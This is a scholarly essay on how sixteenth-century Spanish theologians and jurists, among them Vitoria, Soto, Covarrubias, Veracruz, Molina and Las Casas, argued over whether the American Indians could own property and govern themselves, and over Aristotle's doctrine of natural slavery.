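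Until then the heretic remains the owner in conscience. He may live on his property and give it away, but he may not sell it where a court could still try him, since the buyer might lose both the goods and the money he paid. In Lutheran Germany, where there was no real risk of confiscation, Vitoria thought a Catholic could buy a heretic's land with a clear conscience.

Vitoria concluded that neither unbelief nor any other mortal sin prevented the Indians from being true owners, in public or in private law. His discussion of heresy supports this conclusion, because if a heretic keeps his goods until a court condemns him, people who had never heard of Christ could hardly have lost theirs without a trial. He also pointed out that Christians admitted that Muslims and Jews owned their property, though he called them persistent enemies of Christianity. He thought it harsh to deny the same to the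 Indians, who had done no wrong.

### Summenhart's animals and stars

The last possible ground for denying ownership was lack of reason, so Vitoria asked whether an owner needs reason. Summenhart had argued in his treatise on contracts, printed in 1500, that an owner does not, because to own something is to have a right to put it to one's own use. He reasoned that God gave plants to the animals for food, so animals have dominium over plants, and that God set the sun and stars to rule the day and the night, so they have a right to shine. He also pointed out that the lion is called king of the beasts and the eagle lord of the birds.

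This position fits Summenhart's definition of a right, which he took from Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris in the early fifteenth century. Gerson defined a right as a power that belongs to someone according to the dictate of right reason. Tellkamp explains that, for Summenhart, only God has right reason in the full sense, and human beings share in it. The reason that approves the power could therefore be God's rather than the holder's.

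Tellkamp thinks that Summenhart required an owner to be actively rational. That fits what Summenhart says about human property, but a Latin passage in Tellkamp's notes mentions the dominium that irrational creatures, lifeless things and demons have through their natural gifts. So Vitoria seems to have reported Summenhart accurately.

Vitoria agreed with Summenhart that dominium is a right, and used this against him. He argued that irrational creatures cannot have rights because they cannot suffer a wrong (*iniuria*). Keeping a wolf from its prey or an ox from its pasture does not wrong the animal, and shutting a window does not wrong the sun. If a stag owned the grass, anyone who took it would be a thief.

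Tellkamp quotes further examples from Vitoria's commentary on restitution. A man who stops a raven from eating a corpse does not wrong the raven. Vitoria also asked, if a lion and a bull fight and both have rights, which of them suffers the wrong? He thought that when people commit a wrong by harming an animal, they wrong its owner.

The lecture adds three more arguments:

- Animals do not have dominium even over themselves, since people may kill them for sport, so they cannot have it over other things.
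- Animals belong to human beings more completely than slaves do, and slaves own nothing.
- Only rational creatures are masters of their own acts, because only they can choose. Aquinas had said that animals do not so much move themselves as get moved.

Vitoria argued that killing animals is lawful, citing Aristotle's remark that hunting them is just. He left out Aristotle's extension of this remark to people born to obey, which Sepúlveda later relied on.

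Sylvester Mazzolini, an Italian Dominican who wrote a popular handbook for confessors, had suggested that dominium sometimes means only power, as when fire has dominium over water. Vitoria answered that a robber would then have dominium over his victim, since he has the power to kill him. Vitoria admitted that the dispute might look like a quarrel about a word, but this exchange bears directly on the conquest, because if power were enough for dominium, Cortés would have needed no other title to Mexico.

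### Children and the permanently insane

If reason separates owners from animals, it is unclear how small children can own anything. St Paul had written that an heir, as long as he is a child, is no different from a slave. Vitoria nevertheless held that children can have dominium before they have the use of reason. He argued that they can be wronged, so they have rights, and that dominium is nothing other than a right.

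He supported this with the law of guardianship. A ward's property belongs to someone, but not to the guardian, so it must belong to the ward. Children can also inherit, and an heir takes over the dead person's rights and owns the estate. Vitoria also argued from theology that children already have the image of God on which dominium rests, and that a child exists for his own sake, whereas an animal exists for the sake of something else. The verse from St Paul also calls the young heir "lord of all", which supported Vitoria's argument.

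He then turned to *amentes*, people who lack the use of reason and have no hope of ever having it. He said they seem able to have dominium, because they can suffer a wrong and therefore have a right. He left it to the jurists to decide whether they can have civil dominium, ownership that the courts would recognise. He sounded more confident about children, but the word "seem" is weak evidence of doubt, since the text was not printed until 1557, eleven years after his death, in the Lyon edition *Relectiones Theologicae XII*.

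Vitoria had used the same test five years before the lecture. After the conquest of Peru he wrote to a fellow Dominican, Miguel de Arcos, that if the Indians were monkeys they could not suffer injury. But if they were human beings, and vassals of the emperor as the conquerors said, he could not see how to acquit the conquerors of extreme impiety and tyranny.

### Evidence that the Indians reason

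Vitoria said that, whatever the answer about the insane, the Indians were not insane. He argued that they had the use of reason in their own way, since their affairs had a certain order. They had organised cities, settled marriage, magistrates, overlords, laws, workshops and trade, all of which need reason. They also had a kind of religion, and they did not go wrong about things that are evident to everyone else. He cited no informant for this, and he had never been to the Indies.

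Sepúlveda later granted that such institutions showed the Indians were not wholly without reason. Vitoria needed to show no more than that, because the objection he was answering compared the Indians to animals. But Sepúlveda ranked peoples by how much reason they had, and a list of institutions cannot settle a dispute about degree.

Vitoria also had an argument that did not depend on reports from America. He argued that God and nature do not fail to give most members of a species what they need, that reason is the most distinctive thing about human beings, and that a power nobody ever exercised would be pointless. Individuals can therefore be insane, but hardly the population of a whole continent. This argument relies on a strong belief in providence, which his opponents shared. Even if accepted, it shows only that the Indians had ordinary working reason, not that they had prudence or good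 government.

He conceded that the Indians seemed unintelligent, but blamed this mostly on a bad and barbarous upbringing, and said that even in Spain many peasants differed little from animals. The comparison is condescending, but it helps the Indians, because nobody thought that a Castilian peasant lost his right to his field by being dull. Blaming upbringing also implies that education could change the Indians' supposed backwardness. In *Les dominicains et les Indiens*, Demelemestre treats this kind of explanation as a wider Dominican innovation, in which theologians accepted that social setting affects how people's rational powers develop and used this to explain customs that Spaniards found strange.

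### The reply to Aristotle

Vitoria returned to the slavery objection at the end of the first part. He said Aristotle meant that people of modest intelligence need others to govern them and that this is good for them, as it is good for sons to obey their parents until they come of age and for a wife to obey her husband. On Vitoria's reading, Aristotle certainly did not mean that such people are by nature in someone else's power, with no dominium over themselves or anything else. Vitoria called that condition civil and legal slavery and held that nobody is a slave of that kind by nature. Nor, he said, did Aristotle mean that others may seize such people's inheritance and sell them. When Aristotle called intelligent people natural masters, Vitoria argued, he meant that they have a talent for ruling, not that they may take power over others because they are wiser.

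This is hard to accept as an account of Aristotle, who carefully distinguished a master's rule over slaves from a man's rule over his wife and children. Vitoria merged the two. *Human Dignity in the Thought of Vitoria* describes him as neatly extricating Aristotle without flatly contradicting him, which is about right. Aristotle had great authority with Vitoria's audience, so it was easier to reinterpret him than to reject him.

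However, the reply does not depend on the interpretation. The objection uses "slave" in two senses. The rule that slaves own nothing comes from Roman law and applies to people whom the law has enslaved, while the claim that the Indians are slaves comes from Aristotle and is about their minds. Without a further reason why a weak mind should give a person a slave's legal status, nothing follows about the Indians' property. Sepúlveda later conceded this.

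Vitoria then said that even if the Indians were as inept and stupid as people alleged, nobody could deny them dominium or class them with the slaves of civil law. He immediately added his most important concession to the other side, that their ineptitude might give some ground for subjecting them. He took up this possibility only at the end of the lecture.

### The argument in premises

Vitoria's reasoning in the first part comes to this:

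1. The Indians were in peaceful possession of their goods and territories, and possessors count as owners unless someone shows a reason why not.
2. The only possible reasons are that they were sinners, unbelievers, or without reason.
3. Neither mortal sin nor unbelief takes away dominium.
4. Whoever can suffer a wrong has rights.
5. Dominium is the same as a right.
6. So whoever can suffer a wrong can have dominium.
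7. Children can suffer a wrong before they have the use of reason, and so, it seems, can the permanently insane.
8. So lacking the use of reason does not by itself rule out dominium.
9. In any case, the Indians do have the use of reason.
10. Therefore the Indians were true owners, in both public and private law, before the Spaniards came.

If the Indians have the use of reason, the third possible ground for denying that they own property fails. If they do not, the cases of the child and the insane person show that they might still own things. Pagden (2006), in *Las bases ideológicas de la disputa sobre el dominium*, argues that Vitoria and his successors saw no reason in natural law to doubt that the Indians had been in full and legitimate possession of their lands.

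Vitoria's commentary on restitution contains an answer to a possible objection to his list of reasons. The objection is that a people might have no property because it had never divided the land among its members, and Sepúlveda claimed something close to this about Mexico. Vitoria wrote in the commentary that no people has ever been so barbarous as to doubt that human beings may use things. He thought private property could have begun without any formal agreement, when some people started to farm one piece of land, others farmed another, and each left the others' land alone. He called this virtual or interpretative consent. On that account the Indians needed no written law or deeds of sale to own their fields. And if nobody in Mexico owned a field privately, the land would still have belonged to the lords or the community, not to the first Spaniard who arrived.

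### Whether the test of wrong is circular

The step from suffering a wrong to having rights is more troublesome. Tellkamp explains that in Vitoria's commentary, to wrong someone is to deny him a right by stopping him from using a power he lawfully has. If so, "whoever can suffer a wrong has rights" is true by definition, and it can't persuade anyone who doubts that the Indians have rights. Someone who thinks that taking a natural slave's field is no theft will also say that it doesn't wrong the slave.

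The test still works as an appeal to cases. Most people are more certain that stealing an orphan's inheritance wrongs the orphan than they are of any theory of ownership. An opponent who says that only those who reason can own must explain whom a dishonest guardian robs when he keeps an infant's estate. European courts already treated the infant as the owner. The child's case therefore refutes the rule that ownership requires reason, and the objection to the Indians' ownership depended on that rule or one very like it.

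The test is weaker against Summenhart. He could agree that a shepherd does not wrong a wolf by driving it off, but hold that this is because God gave human beings a stronger claim to the sheep. The wolf could then still have a weaker right. To show that animals have no rights at all, Vitoria has to rely on his other arguments, that animals cannot choose their acts and that they exist for human use. Those arguments, rather than the test, distinguish animals from owners, because they explain why an animal cannot be wronged.

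Having a right is also different from owning property. Vitoria made the two equivalent by using dominium in the broadest of his three senses, and he admitted in his commentary that this was a loose use of the word, though a common one in moral theology. In the stricter senses, a person can have a right without having dominium. His examples are a wife, who has rights in relation to her husband without being his superior, and a man who has a right to the fruits of an orchard but does not own the orchard.

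Slaves are an awkward case for Vitoria. The commentary says that a master may not kill his slave, which implies that a slave can be wronged and so, by Vitoria's test, should have dominium. Yet Vitoria relied on the rule that slaves own nothing to prove that animals own nothing. The two claims are compatible only if a slave has rights in the broad sense while civil law denies him property. In that case, someone who can be wronged does not necessarily have property in the legal sense. This probably also explains why Vitoria left the civil ownership of the insane to the jurists.

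The gap hardly matters for Vitoria's original purpose. He wrote that in questions of restitution it is enough that someone has wronged another person over a thing the other had any power to use, whether as owner, possessor or holder of some lesser right. A Spaniard who had taken an Indian's field without a just title would have to give it back, and a confessor would not first need to decide what kind of right the Indian had.

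### Reason, the image of God and existing for one's own sake

Vitoria gave more than one account of why human beings can own things, and modern readers disagree about which is basic. Tellkamp concludes that rationality is the only criterion for rights and dominium. Langella finds their basis in the image of God, in both the commentary and the lecture. Vitoria's remark that a child exists for his own sake suggests a third foundation. The cases Vitoria discusses help to distinguish these views.

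| Possible basis of dominium | Animal | Small child | Permanently insane adult | Dull adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using reason now | no | no | no | yes |
| Using reason now or later | no | yes | no | yes |
| Having God's image by nature | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Existing for one's own sake | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Vitoria's answer | cannot own | can own | seems able to own | can own |

The actual use of reason cannot be the basis of ownership, because small children lack it and Vitoria says they own things. Their case also poses a problem for his argument, taken from Aquinas, that animals lack dominium because they are not masters of their acts. In another lecture, quoted in *Human Dignity in the Thought of Vitoria*, he defined coming to the use of reason as becoming master of one's actions. By that definition infants are not yet masters of their actions, so if ownership required such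 mastery, they could not own anything.

Tellkamp's view still holds if rationality means having a rational nature rather than exercising reason. But then it is very close to Langella's, since Vitoria said that human beings are God's image through their reasoning powers. The two views differ mainly in emphasis. A philosopher who did not believe in God could accept the claim about rational nature, but the image of God explains why that nature should matter so much.

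The hardest case is the permanently insane adult. The table is based on the assumption that such a person still has God's image, because he belongs to a rational species even though his own reason will never work. Vitoria made this argument about children, but for the insane he relied only on their ability to suffer a wrong. Still, he gave no sign of thinking that an insane person existed for other people's use, as he thought an ox did.

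The idea that a human being exists for his own sake would also have been a stronger reply to Aristotle than the one Vitoria gave. Aristotle's natural slave is a tool, which exists for its user. Aquinas had taught that God governs rational creatures for their own sake and other creatures for the sake of the rational ones. If that is true of every human being, nobody is a slave by nature in Aristotle's strict sense, however little he can reason. Vitoria used this idea in his paragraph on children but not against natural slavery.

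The defence therefore depends more on facts about the Indians for some charges than for others. It does not depend on their intelligence, since Vitoria allows that they might be as stupid as anyone claimed. If they had no use of reason at all, they would still seem to have rights, although he was less sure about their property in law. Their humanity does matter to the defence, but few theologians disputed it by 1539, and Paul III had declared it two years earlier.

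This holds better for private than for public dominium. A child can own an estate, but a guardian runs it and may overrule him. Likewise, a person without reason can be a ruler in law as long as someone else governs. Queen Joanna of Castile had been confined as a madwoman for thirty years when Vitoria gave his lecture, and she kept her title while her son Charles governed. But if a whole people lacked reason, none of them could act as guardian or regent, and outsiders would have to govern. Vitoria therefore had to point to the Indians' magistrates, laws and cities to show that they governed themselves lawfully, and did not merely have a claim to be governed well.

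## Soto, Covarrubias and Veracruz on why greater wisdom gives no title

Vitoria denied that people lose their property by being dull-witted, but he thought dullness might give others some ground to rule them. Domingo de Soto considered what a wiser person may do with a less wise one, and ruled out owning him, living off him or taking his goods. Diego de Covarrubias, a canon lawyer, addressed the charge that the Indians were barbarians. Alonso de la Veracruz, an Augustinian friar, asked in Mexico whether Spaniards could take land that Indian communities left unploughed.

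Soto did not simply follow Vitoria, since he gave his relectio *De dominio* in 1535, four years before Vitoria's lecture on the Indies. Scattola (2009), in *Domingo de Soto e la fondazione della scuola di Salamanca*, places it some months before Vitoria's classroom lectures on justice that same year. In the relectio, Soto asked by what right Spain held its new overseas empire and answered that in truth he did not know. He returned to the subject in *De iustitia et iure* ("On Justice and Right"), published in 1553 and revised in 1556. Mäkinen counts twenty-seven reprints across Europe during the century, so many readers knew the school's theory of ownership from Soto.

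### Soto's definition of dominium

Soto began his discussion of contracts with dominium. Scattola explains that people who make an exchange must each have a right to what they hand over, so a theory of fair exchange has to begin with ownership. Ownership depends on freedom, because a person can give away a thing or his labour only if he is not under someone else's dominium.

Tellkamp (2004), in *Esclavitud, dominio y libertad humana según Domingo de Soto*, traces how Soto arrived at his definition of dominium. Soto began with Gerson's formula, a power to take things for one's own lawful use. He disagreed with Summenhart that dominium is the same as a right, because dominium always involves superiority. A son has a right to be fed by his father, but he is not his father's lord. Soto also thought the formula was too loose, because it would make anyone who may use a thing its owner. A man with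 the use of a garden may eat its fruit and even pass that use on to someone else, but he cannot sell the garden.

In the treatise, Soto defined dominium as a faculty and right over a thing, to use it for one's own benefit in any way the law permits. Pagden quotes Soto's explanation that an owner can also sell the thing, give it away or abandon it.

Soto held that only a being with free will can have dominium, so a donkey uses the straw it eats but does not own it. He counted the Indians as owners because they were rational and acted voluntarily. This test is narrower than Vitoria's, under which anyone who can be wronged has rights, even a person who will never reason. But Sepúlveda could not easily use Soto's test against the Indians, because a foolish man chooses what to do with his field just as a prudent man does.

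Small children were again a difficulty, and Soto said they have dominium before they are allowed to exercise it. Pagden compares this to the lawyers' distinction between *dominium utile*, the limited right to hold and use a thing, and *dominium directum*, the superior right of the holder's lord. On this comparison, the child has the first and the parent or guardian keeps the second. Someone could therefore be an owner while under supervision, and later writers could describe the Indians in the same way.

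### What a natural slave keeps

Soto did not reject natural slavery, which he defined as the rule of people with finer minds over people who are dull and rude. But he also wrote that human nature alone gives no reason why one person should serve rather than another. Tellkamp takes this to mean that the differences that justify such rule are accidental, such as a poor upbringing, and that education can remove them.

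Soto then changed what the natural master may do. Tosi, in *Raízes teológicas dos direitos subjetivos modernos*, quotes his rule that the master may not use natural slaves for his own benefit, as if they were his property, but must treat them as free and independent people and teach them for their own good. By Soto's definition, dominium means using something for one's own benefit, so the natural master has no dominium over the slave and instead has something closer to a teacher's duty.

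Soto's argument about property runs as follows:

1. People become legal slaves by selling themselves or by being captured in a just war, and they lose their liberty.
2. Natural slaves have done neither, and dullness does not take liberty away.
3. Liberty is the foundation of dominium.
4. So natural slaves lose none of their goods.

The argument depends on its second step, which Aristotle would have denied. Soto's reason for it was that all human beings are born free by natural law, and no human law can override natural law. Tellkamp traces this claim to the belief that God made human beings in his own image, with a free will. The argument would therefore do little to persuade a strict Aristotelian, but Sepúlveda was also a Christian and could not easily dismiss it.

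Soto added that although Aristotle had applied natural slavery to whole barbarian nations, dull people also live in Christian cities, sometimes in the same family as clever ones, and nobody thinks their neighbours may rob them. By the same reasoning, a difference in intelligence could not justify theft in Mexico. Sepúlveda agreed that lesser intelligence did not void property, but held that the Indians lost their goods by resisting rightful rule.

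Soto also denied that Christians could invade unbelievers' lands because their rough customs made them look like natural slaves. Aristotle's remark about hunting people born to obey seemed to support such a war, but Soto said it applied only to people who wander like wild beasts, respect no agreements and invade other people's property wherever they go. On that reading the war is a defence against attackers. The description hardly fits the Indians, since the Spaniards had crossed an ocean to reach them. Like Vitoria's reading of Aristotle, Soto's is more charitable than accurate, because Aristotle does not require the victims to have injured anyone.

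Modern readers differ over whether Soto thought the Indians were natural slaves. Tellkamp says he did, in a weak sense, and that this condition would end once they learned to use their reason properly. Tosi stresses that Soto kept the doctrine of natural slavery out of respect for Aristotle, and modelled Spanish relations with the Indians on those between father and son or husband and wife. On both readings the Indians stay free and keep their goods, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But both readings also make the Spaniards instructors. Soto's rule about whom the instruction must benefit does not settle whether anyone may impose it, a question his colleague Cano pressed.

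Soto separated property from political authority as Vitoria had, but used the word *dominium* more strictly. He thought that *dominium* belonged properly to the household, and Tosi points out that, in the exact sense of the word, Soto did not think a king had *dominium* over his subjects. Soto also wrote a separate text against those who claimed a right to subdue and punish the Indians. Meirinhos (2016) conjectures that he meant it for *De iustitia et iure* and then left it out.

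### Covarrubias on barbarity

Diego de Covarrubias y Leyva (1512–1577) was a jurist. According to *La théorie du droit de Diego de Covarrubias y Leyva*, he studied canon and civil law at Salamanca from 1527 while also attending theology classes, and later held high office under Philip II. He lectured on the justice of war against the Indians in the late 1540s, when Sepúlveda was trying to get his dialogue printed.

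Covarrubias held that all human beings are free by nature and that slavery came from the law of nations. He took Aristotle's natural slaves to be people who roam the woods without laws or any form of government. He doubted that the Indians were such people, because they lived in cities, towns and villages and had kings they obeyed. Vitoria used much the same evidence, but Covarrubias applied it to a narrower question, whether the Indians had a political life at all. Sepúlveda made barbarity a matter of degree, but Covarrubias treated it as the absence of political life, so by his definition any people with a working government falls outside Aristotle's doctrine.

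This gives the Indians of Mexico and Peru a very good defence, but it is less useful for the many peoples of the Americas who lived in small bands without towns or kings. For them Covarrubias had to rely on natural freedom, and the description of their customs would not help. Soto's account of the wild men whom Aristotle allowed others to hunt has the same gap, although Soto at least allowed the hunting only if the wild men had invaded someone's property.

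### Veracruz and uncultivated land

People who accepted that the Indians could own land might still say that they did not own the land they left idle. Pagden describes an argument of this kind among the crown's early advisers. They reasoned that civil society in Roman law rested on property, so a people that had never formed a civil society had no property relations, and its territory was open space where it happened to live, free for the first occupier. Pagden thinks Spaniards found this fairly plausible in the Caribbean, but much less so after they had seen Mexico and Peru. The theologians rejected it whatever the facts were, because they thought rights came from nature and existed before civil society. English settlers relied on similar reasoning in North America, and the Norwegian government used it against the reindeer-herding Sami as late as the 1980s.

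Alonso de la Veracruz (c. 1507–1584) studied under Vitoria and Soto, moved to Mexico in 1536 and worked for years among the Purépecha of Michoacán, whose language he learned. When the University of Mexico opened in 1553, he took a chair of theology there, and in 1553–54 he lectured on the dominium of unbelievers and on just war. The lectures remained unpublished until the twentieth century, when the Jesuit historian Ernest Burrus found the manuscript and published it with an English translation.

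Veracruz asked whether a Spaniard who held an Indian town by a valid royal grant could in good conscience occupy its lands as he pleased, including uncultivated ones, to graze his herds or grow grain. The lawful grant and the unfarmed land make this a favorable case for the Spaniard. Such cases were common because cattle and sheep were spreading quickly across central Mexico and needed pasture.

Veracruz distinguished what the king had granted from what the town owned. An encomienda gave its holder a right to tribute, not to land. He also held that dominium over a territory rests first with the community, which may transfer authority to a ruler. Land inside a town's boundaries therefore belonged to the town, or to people in it, whether or not anyone had ploughed it. A settler who took it on his own authority was obliged to return it.

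The argument depends on the difference between not using a thing and abandoning it. On Soto's definition, an owner can abandon his property only by choice, and leaving a field empty is not that choice. Castilian towns also held woods and pastures that nobody cultivated, and the lack of crops did not entitle a stranger to fence off a town's common. An opponent who denied Indian towns the same protection needed a further reason, usually the Indians' supposed inferiority. Veracruz rejected this from experience, writing that the Indians were neither children nor madmen, and that they had had magistrates and a suitable form of government before the Spaniards came.

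Veracruz allowed Spaniards to farm land they bought from the Indians. He devoted a separate question to whether such purchases were honest, since a buyer who paid well below the just price had wronged the seller. The common good provides a harder exception. López Lomelí (2002) finds in the lectures a rule of natural law that puts the general welfare above the interests of either party to the conflict. Under that rule, a public authority might assign a town's unneeded land to people who would use it, but a private settler could not take it for himself.

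This exception is a weakness, because after the conquest the authority who judged the common good was a Spanish viceroy, and Spanish settlers were part of the public whose good he weighed. It fits Veracruz's final aim, which López Lomelí says was to make the Spanish presence and occupation of the land just. Haar, Kaufmann and Müller (2021), in *Civilization*, summarise Tellkamp's similar view that Veracruz defended Indian ownership of land in central Mexico while taking the rightfulness of Spanish colonisation for granted. Owners could therefore keep idle land against the claims of individual Spaniards, but their hold on it was less secure against the state. The king could make the same kind of claim on a Castilian town's commons, but officials of a foreign conqueror were not judging its people.

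### Slavery by purchase and capture

None of these writers opposed slavery as such. Soto protected the natural slave by distinguishing him from legal slaves, who had really lost their liberty. His account of how legal slaves lost it was conventional.

Soto recognized two ways a person could legitimately become a slave. The first was sale. He thought liberty was worth more than gold but less than life, so a person in extreme need could sell himself to survive. The second was capture in a just war. An old etymology derived *servus* ("slave") from *servare* ("to save"), because the victor had spared a prisoner he might have killed. Soto said nature intends liberty, and slavery is natural only in a secondary way, as a punishment that follows from sin.

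Tellkamp finds Soto's acceptance of legal slavery hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. Soto held that no one owns his own life, since only God does, and that dominium requires a superior and an inferior. If human beings are equal by nature, it is unclear how one can own another. Tellkamp suggests that the master owns only the use of the slave, not his life, but doubts that this rescues the theory, because the slave still serves entirely for someone else's benefit. Tellkamp also says that legal slaves lose every right, but this goes too far, because Soto's own example against Summenhart was that a master must feed his slave and that the slave has a right to the food.

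Just war was the more dangerous of the two for the Indians. Soto relied on the French Dominican Pierre de la Palud (c. 1275–1342), who held that a free man captured in a just war becomes a slave, unless he and his captors are all Christians. This exemption brings back a difference between believers and unbelievers that the school had worked hard to remove from the law of property. Under it, Spaniards could enslave an Indian they captured in a just war, but not a Frenchman. The Indians' liberty therefore depended on whether the wars against them were just, so it mattered a great deal that Soto refused to count superior wisdom as a cause of war.

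Soto applied the same rules to the Portuguese trade in African slaves. If Africans sold themselves freely, he saw no reason to call the trade a crime. But if the reports of fraud and force were true, as they seemed to him to be, the Portuguese had to free the people they held, even if they never got their money back. He also rejected the excuse that slavery brought Africans to Christianity, calling it an insult to a faith that must be taught by persuasion and in complete freedom. According to IERDJ (2023), a French research report on the Atlantic slave trade, lawyers know the school's debates on the Indians well but hardly know its views on enslaving Africans.

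In 1573 the jurist Bartolomé de Albornoz asked how a buyer could know that a slave had been justly captured. Vitoria had said that someone who acts in a doubtful matter must first find out what he can, and a buyer in Lisbon or Seville who followed this rule would have bought very few slaves.

### Molina's slaves as owners

The Jesuit Luis de Molina (1535–1600), who taught theology at Évora in Portugal, examined the slave trade region by region in his own *De iustitia et iure*, which began to appear in 1593. He thought slavery lawful under certain conditions. In *A questão da escravatura em Luís de Molina*, Rebalde (2021) argues that he defined those conditions precisely in order to narrow the practice and expose its injustices. García Añoveros adds that Molina personally opposed the enslavement of black Africans.

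Molina also separated ownership from liberty, which Soto had linked. He kept the general rule that what a slave acquires belongs to the master, but allowed exceptions. A slave could own what someone gave him on condition that the master should not have it, what he saved from his food, what he earned beyond a sum agreed with his master, and the compensation due to him for an injury.

Simmermacher (2014) explains the principle with the Latin phrase in her title, *Non qua servus est, sed qua homo* ("not as a slave but as a human being"). Molina, like Vitoria, took a wrong to be the denial of a right. Since the slave remains human, his master can wrong him, and so he has rights against his master. Vitoria's test therefore applies to the slave, whom Vitoria had used as his example of someone who owns nothing.

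In practice these rights were weak. Simmermacher says that slaves could not go to court to enforce them, because the same human law that allowed slavery denied them legal standing. The publisher's account of Molina's *On Slavery and the Slave Trade* (2024), translated into English by Daniel Schwartz and Jörg Tellkamp, says that slaves could sue their owners in some circumstances and kept the freedom to marry and make contracts. Both can be true if the courts heard slaves only in exceptional cases, as Roman courts had.

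Molina's view would have strengthened the Indians' claim to their goods, since even proof that they were slaves would no longer have shown that they owned nothing. It gave much less support to their claims to personal freedom and self-rule, since a slave could own his savings and a few gifts while his master decided where he lived and what work he did.

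## Las Casas's case that the Indians are not inferior and must consent

Las Casas agreed with Vitoria and Soto that the Indians owned their goods, but he knew the Indies at first hand. He had gone to the Caribbean in 1502 and once held an encomienda there. When he answered Sepúlveda in 1550, he argued that Sepúlveda had misunderstood what Aristotle meant by a barbarian and had false information about the Indians. He also argued that even a wiser people may not force its rule on another, and over the next fifteen years he developed this into a theory of consent.

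### Four kinds of barbarian

Sepúlveda's first ground for war was that the Indians were barbarians and so natural subjects of a better people. Las Casas answered that the word "barbarian" has four meanings and that only one of them has anything to do with natural slavery. He explained them in the first five chapters of his Latin *Apologia*, which Gomes (2024), in *Tomás de Aquino e os Bárbaros na Apologia de Las Casas*, summarises one by one. Las Casas numbered the kinds, and the names here are only for convenience:

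1. Savage barbarians are people of any nation who throw off reason and behave with extreme cruelty, from anger, hatred or temperament. Las Casas put the Spanish conquerors in this class.
2. Foreign barbarians are people whose speech the speaker does not understand, or who have no written form of their own language.
3. Lawless barbarians lack the reason they would need to govern themselves. They have no laws, rulers, settled marriage or trade, and they live scattered in forests and mountains as animals do.
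4. Unbelieving barbarians are all those who do not know Christ, however wise or well governed they are, because he thought that only the Gospel could cleanse a people of its vices.

Las Casas held that only lawless people are barbarians in the strict sense, and that Aristotle was writing about them in the first book of the *Politics*. The word's other meanings can apply to admirable people. St John Chrysostom called the three Magi barbarians, and the Greeks and Romans used the word for each other.

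Las Casas's *In Defense of the Indians* calls the Indians barbarians but compares them with the barbarians in the third book of the *Politics*, who have hereditary kings and govern themselves by law and custom. He classed the barbarians in that book as foreign barbarians. In the Eighth Reply, as Glanville and colleagues translate it, he likewise put the Indians in this second category and mentioned no other. His *Apologetic History of the Indies*, a huge Spanish work that he probably wrote after Valladolid, classes them chiefly as unbelievers and secondly as foreign barbarians. He considered them foreign because they had no writing, spoke Spanish badly and obeyed their kings with remarkable humility. He called their unbelief "purely negative", meaning that they had never heard of Christ and so had not sinned by not believing in him.

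These differences do not affect his conclusion, because he did not think that foreignness or unbelief takes away the capacity to govern. In all three works he denied that the Indians were lawless barbarians. (He was wrong that none of them could write. The Maya, some of whom lived in his own diocese, had a full writing system.)

Las Casas's classification of barbarians matches his authorities less closely than he claimed. Gomes traces it to Aquinas's commentary on the *Politics*, which distinguishes people who are barbarians absolutely, because they lack reason, from those who are barbarians only in relation to someone else. But Aquinas also thought that reason leads people to write, so he took the absence of writing as a sign of barbarism, along with the absence of sensible laws. Las Casas treated the lack of writing as a minor defect that is not evidence about a people's reason. Part of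 the text therefore supported Sepúlveda, who cited Aquinas and emphasized the Indians' lack of letters.

Aristotle's passage on barbarian kings is awkward for Las Casas too. Aristotle said that barbarians tolerate despotic rule because they are more servile than Greeks. Las Casas instead praised the subjects' patience under heavy burdens as a virtue. Sepúlveda had taken the Mexicans' obedience to their kings as proof that they were born to slavery, which is closer to what Aristotle meant. Las Casas's stronger point was that Aristotle also called these kingdoms lawful and stable. He argued that no kingdom could last long if its rulers lacked the use of reason.

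### Why natural slaves must be rare

Las Casas agreed that lawless barbarians are slaves by nature and that wiser people should govern them, but he argued that hardly any such people exist. He reasoned that nature's works are God's works, so nature almost always produces whole creatures, and few people are born lame or blind. He also held that God takes more care over rational creatures than over any others, so mistakes of nature, such as a human being who cannot reason, must be rarer among humans than among animals. He concluded that no whole country could be stupid, and certainly not the peoples of the Indies, who he believed outnumbered the rest of mankind.

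He also argued that God wants to save everyone, but that people without reason could not seek or love God. If a large part of humanity lacked reason, God's plan would mostly have failed. Las Casas cited Aquinas's teaching that God made the more perfect kinds of being in greater numbers, and that more angels stayed loyal than fell. Aristotle had written in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that brutish people are rare.

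Las Casas's argument from providence is longer than Vitoria's earlier one and has more weaknesses. Aquinas believed in providence and still allowed, in the commentary Las Casas was using, that a harsh climate could make most people in a region dull. Las Casas himself suggested that the inhabitants of Barbary, a whole province, might once have been lawless barbarians. He also counted people as lawless barbarians if depraved customs had made them irrational. Even if providence rules out a nation of people born without reason, a bad custom can spread through an entire nation, so he needed evidence about the Indians' customs.

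### What Christians owed to lawless barbarians

Las Casas limited what anyone could do even to true natural slaves. Only a king or the ruler of a state, not a private adventurer, could make them live in a civilised way, and even a ruler had to win them over gently. Aristotle had allowed the wise to hunt such people like wild animals. Las Casas replied "Valeat Aristoteles" ("farewell, Aristotle"), because Christ had commanded everyone to love his neighbour. Las Casas argued that God had made these people in his image, that Christ had died for them, and that some of them might be destined for heaven. They therefore had a right to kindness from Christians, and nobody could kill them or load them like pack animals.

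Las Casas still expected them to work for their masters, which he thought would benefit both sides. In his view, they had a right to gentle treatment and instruction, but not to govern themselves. This put him closer to Soto than his farewell to Aristotle suggests.

Schulz (2019), in *Bartolomé de Las Casas' Cultural Turn in His Interpretation of Aristotle*, compares the farewell with an earlier outburst. Las Casas claimed that in 1519, arguing against the bishop of Darién before the young Charles V, he had called Aristotle a heathen now burning in hell. Schulz reports that two specialists doubt whether he could have argued so well from Aristotle then, since he did not join the Dominicans until three years later. Las Casas learned to use Aristotle against his opponents, perhaps because he could not simply dismiss the leading philosopher of the universities.

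In the *Apologetic History*, Las Casas distinguished lawless barbarians from people of weak mind who live in ordinary societies. The latter need direction from others but always remain free. Like Vitoria, he held that an aptitude for ruling does not make a person anyone's master, since kings would then be the slaves of any wise men among their subjects.

Las Casas accepted Sepúlveda's axiom that the less perfect should obey the more perfect only where nature joins two things into one, as it joins matter and form or body and soul. Spaniards and Indians were separate peoples with their own rulers, so the axiom gave neither any authority over the other.

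### The evidence about Indian societies

In the *Apologia*, as quoted in Salem Press' *In Defense of the Indians*, Las Casas promised to prove in a second part that Indian laws could have won the admiration of the sages of Athens. The *Apologetic History* contains the evidence. Schulz explains that Las Casas organised it around three kinds of prudence from Aristotle and Aquinas: governing oneself, running a household and ruling a city. He gave political prudence the most space because it presupposes the other two.

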